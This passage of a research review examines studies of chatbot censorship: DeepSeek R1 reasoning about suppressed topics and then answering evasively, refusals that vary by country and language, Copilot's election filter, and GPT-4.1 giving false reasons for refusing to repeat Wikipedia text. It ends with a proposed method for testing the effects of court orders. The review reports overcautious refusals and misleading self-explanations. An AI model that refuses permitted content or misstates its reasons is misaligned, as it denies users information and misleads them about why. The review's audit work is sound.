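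*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, an audit of DeepSeek's R1 model, found even more evasion relative to refusals. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the reasoning with the answer.

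R1 returned an error or a blank reply on only 12 topics. On 72 others, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Counting only the errors and blank replies gives a suppression rate of under 2%, while including the 72 evasive answers raises it to 13%. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

The keyword count is rough, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words. The comparison was also weak, because all 20 of its topics were unrelated to China and the researchers added "in China" only to the sensitive prompts. The audit is still good evidence that R1 often avoided these subjects, but it does not show whether a filter, the training or the data was responsible.

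### Which politicians will a chatbot describe?

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, covered more countries. They used the prompt "Tell me about ..." to ask 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 answers they analysed, only 3.3% were refusals.

Those refusals often concerned people from the developer's own country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini, with Google's default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. No American law requires a chatbot to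 avoid describing American politicians, so Gemini's refusals were presumably Google's own choice.

Unlike the other Chinese models, Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures, but it tended to leave things out. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. This method works poorly for China, because the models agreed about crimes for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures. Most of the models are also Western, so a Chinese model that reflects a Chinese view of history may appear to suppress information.

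Some of the refusals may occur simply because the model lacks the information, for example when the question is about an obscure diplomat.

### Asking in English or in Chinese

The language of a prompt can affect a chatbot's answer even when nobody is trying to suppress anything. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", without naming a country. They sent each prompt in English and in Chinese to four American and three Chinese models, with three different sets of instructions, and got 2,520 answers. A bilingual reader recorded which country's rules each answer described.

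Without extra instructions, the models gave many answers that were general or compared several countries. When Wang and Suresh told them to give a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts assumed American rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. All seven models leaned the same way. For single answers in English, the Chinese models assumed American rules more often than the American models did (81.1% versus 69.6%).

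The company's home country therefore cannot explain this result. The most likely reason is that English text about taxes and rights is often about the United States, while Chinese text about them is often about China. Wang and Suresh cannot rule out human feedback during training, differences in translation or hidden localisation by the providers. Their prompts were also much shorter than most real questions. Still, someone in Vancouver who asks in Chinese what she may legally say about a politician could easily get an answer based on the wrong country's law.

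Microsoft's Copilot blocked answers about elections far more often in some languages than in others. In 2024, Stanusch and colleagues gave it 100 questions about that year's European and American elections in ten languages, asking each one twice. A separate layer of software often blocked the answer and suggested a web search. For the European elections, it blocked 93% of answers in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German.

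Three months later the researchers repeated 50 of the questions in four languages. The blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now roughly 30% in all four languages. Microsoft had made the languages more consistent, mainly by blocking far less. The figures therefore describe only one product at particular times in 2024, but they show how quickly a company can change what users see without telling them.

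In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) reports that models' answers about Taiwan can differ by language. Ko asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan). DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, while GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages.

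Ko suggests that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at English speakers, but the evidence is thin. The other two Chinese models Ko cites, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi, did worse in English by only one question each. DeepSeek's four-question difference is more notable, but ten questions are too few to show a deliberate policy. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers personally and used a second reviewer only for unclear cases. The test measures agreement with Ko's view of a disputed question rather than accuracy.

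### A study that found no effect of country

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) sent 3,600 politically sensitive prompts to seven models and concluded, contrary to Liu and colleagues, that the distribution of refusals does not differ across countries. Half the prompts came from tweets that X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. The other half came from a list of subjects sensitive in China, which a language model had rewritten to fit six countries.

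Yet Yadav and colleagues also report that the models answered prompts about the United States and France most often, and refused prompts about China and Russia most often. Each model's general strictness stayed fairly constant across countries. Llama 3.1 8B refused a lot whichever country the prompt concerned, and Mixtral refused little. This is compatible with a country effect, because strict and lenient models can both refuse more often when a prompt concerns certain countries.

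The rewritten prompts also differed in more than the country's name. A question about a protest in Hong Kong might become one about a protest in Paris with a different history and level of violence. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using otherwise identical requests, and they tested newer models, so their result is more convincing on this point.

### Nobody moved the user

| Study | Developer | Language | Subject | User's location |
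|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Varied | English, with Chinese for the Chinese models | Varied, with all else equal | Not varied |
| *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* | DeepSeek only | Mandarin only | Sensitive Chinese topics and a few others | Not varied |
| Noels and colleagues | Varied | Up to six languages | Varied by politician's birthplace | Not varied |
| Wang and Suresh | Varied | English and Chinese | No country named | Not varied |
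| Stanusch and colleagues | Varied | Ten languages for Copilot | European and American elections | Dutch network address where possible |
| Ko | Varied | English and Chinese | Taiwan only | Not varied |
| Yadav and colleagues | Varied | Not varied | Varied, but with different wording | Not varied |

None of these studies shows whether a person in Ankara and a person in Toronto get different answers to the same question in the same language. Most of the researchers sent their prompts through an API, which is cheap and easy to repeat. However, a provider may apply its country rules only in the consumer app, where it has better information about the user, so an API study could miss them.

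Two other examples suggest that location matters. X hid some of Grok's posts in Turkey but left them visible elsewhere, and OpenAI reportedly planned to adapt some ChatGPT answers to Emirati law. The first example concerns posts Grok had already written and the second is a plan, so neither shows how often new answers differ by country.

### Explanations other than law

Training data could produce many of these differences without anyone at the company choosing them. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, which found that even Western models avoid subjects banned in China when the prompt is in simplified Chinese characters, but not when it is in traditional characters. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones, so the models had probably learned from text that Chinese censors had filtered.

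In that case law is still an indirect cause. Chinese censorship changed what people published, and an American company then trained a model on the result. No official had to contact the company. A court could not easily reverse the effect, because the training data would still lack the censored articles.

Company policy explains some very large differences between chatbots. In the election study, Gemini blocked 98% of the questions and ChatGPT blocked hardly any, although the researchers tested both from the Netherlands. Although the EU's strictest rules already covered Google's search engine but not yet ChatGPT, no law required Google to block nearly every question about an election. Google apparently blocked them to avoid the risk of an embarrassing mistake, as the theory of collateral censorship would predict.

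Uneven safety work best explains Copilot's language gap. European law may have contributed to the filter, since the European Commission asked Microsoft about election risks in March and May 2024. Dutch journalists had also shown that Copilot would write election propaganda, and Microsoft promised safeguards in response. But if European law had also caused the language gap, the filter should have worked at least as well in Greek, German and Dutch as in English. The filter more likely worked best in English because Microsoft had developed or tested it mainly in English.

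General caution about offensive wording also affects refusals. When Yadav and colleagues replaced their provocative prompts with a neutral question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same subjects, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37% to 7% and Llama 3.3's from 32% to 1%. Most of those refusals were therefore probably reactions to the prompts' wording rather than their subject.

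A chatbot's own explanation does not help much in choosing between these causes. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles. In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals, but it repeated many longer articles. It sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

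### Where the evidence does point to law

The evidence that law causes the differences is strongest in China, where providers must suppress certain political content. Chinese models refuse the kinds of requests the government is known to fear, and do so much more often when the requests concern China. DeepSeek's API sometimes returns the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests that the company added a filter on purpose, since training data alone would not produce an error message.

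Even so, the law does not determine exactly what a model refuses. Baidu and DeepSeek work under the same rules, but Baidu's chatbot rarely refused to describe Chinese politicians. Each company has to guess what regulators will tolerate, and may leave information out rather than refuse to answer. The Chinese models also refused English requests from researchers apparently outside China, though the rules are meant for services offered to the public in China.

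No comparable measurement exists for Germany, France or Turkey. heise online found that Grok gave the correct answer about Campact's funding after the Hamburg injunction, which suggests that the order worked. But nobody had measured how often Grok made the false claim before the injunction, and xAI might have changed the model for another reason.

Dai and colleagues have come closest to observing a legal effect as it happened. Their system, AI Watchman, sends 3,121 Wikipedia articles to models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about every two weeks and records which articles the models refuse to repeat. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills, at about the same time that Texas legislators passed a bill that would let people sue anyone who distributes the pills by mail.

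The timing suggests that the Texas bill may have had an effect, but the bill concerned sending pills, not describing them. OpenAI had released GPT-5 only a month earlier and may still have been adjusting it. In August, GPT-4.1 had started refusing much more text about Israel, and Dai and colleagues mention no new law that could explain the change. Without a comparison between users in Texas and users elsewhere, it is impossible to tell whether the bill had any effect.

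### A test that could isolate the law

Researchers could combine the repeated testing of AI Watchman with the matching that Liu and colleagues used, and add the user's location. They would send the same prompts before and after a court order, from inside and outside the country.

An injunction against one false claim, such as the Hamburg order, would suit this test well because it has a date and a reader can easily check whether an answer repeats the claim. The Turkish order of July 2025 would be a poor choice because it listed existing posts, and xAI was changing Grok that same week because of outrage in many countries.

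The researchers would need to start before the court ruled, so they would follow several pending lawsuits, some of which would settle. They would write prompts about the disputed claim and matching prompts about a similar false claim that no court was considering. Volunteers in the country and abroad would send both sets every day through the ordinary app, using new accounts and the same language. The invented figures below show how often the chatbot might make each claim before and after the order.

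| Disputed claim, inside the country | Disputed claim, outside | Similar claim, everywhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 10% | 40% to 40% | 40% to 40% | The provider obeyed the order only in that country |
| 40% to 10% | 40% to 10% | 40% to 40% | The provider applied the order worldwide |
| 40% to 10% | 40% to 10% | 40% to 10% | The provider released a better model, or became more cautious in general |

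The researchers would estimate the effect of location by subtracting the change outside the country from the change inside it. This gives a fall of 30 points in the first row and zero in the second, although in the second row the order changed the answers everywhere. Comparing only locations would wrongly suggest that the order had done nothing, which is why the similar claim is necessary. To interpret the third row, the researchers would also have to test chatbots from companies that the order did not cover.

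With 1,000 replies in each group before and after the order, the margin of error on the 30-point fall would be about six points either way. This sample would be large enough to detect a rule that usually works, but it could miss a fall of three points. The true margin would be wider if many replies came from the same few prompts, so using many different prompts would be better than repeating a few.

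To separate the effect of language from that of location, the volunteers should test a Turkish order in both Turkish and English, inside and outside Turkey. If only the Turkish answers changed, and they changed as much in Berlin as in Ankara, the provider would be using language as a substitute for location. Volunteers in Turkey should avoid asking for insults to the president, since a prosecutor might hold them responsible.

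Researchers could test the effect of insult and hate speech laws more broadly by turning into prompts the posts that particular governments have had blocked. Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, analysed tweets censored in five countries between 2011 and 2020. The largest category in Germany and France was harmful content such as racism and hate speech, while in India and Turkey it was political content. If a chatbot followed each country's law, its answers should vary by user location in a similar way.

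The result could still be misleading because a provider may fix an answer when it receives a complaint, months before the court rules, so the researchers should record the dates of both the complaint and the order. Search results also differ by country, so the volunteers should save the sources or turn search off. People who code the answers should not know where or when each one was collected, and they should count evasions and omissions as well as refusals.

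An appeal would be a useful second test. If a higher court lifted the injunction and the old answers returned within days, but only in that country, a new model or different training data would be very unlikely to explain the change. If the answers did not return, the provider might have permanently corrected the claim or decided that the subject was not worth the risk.
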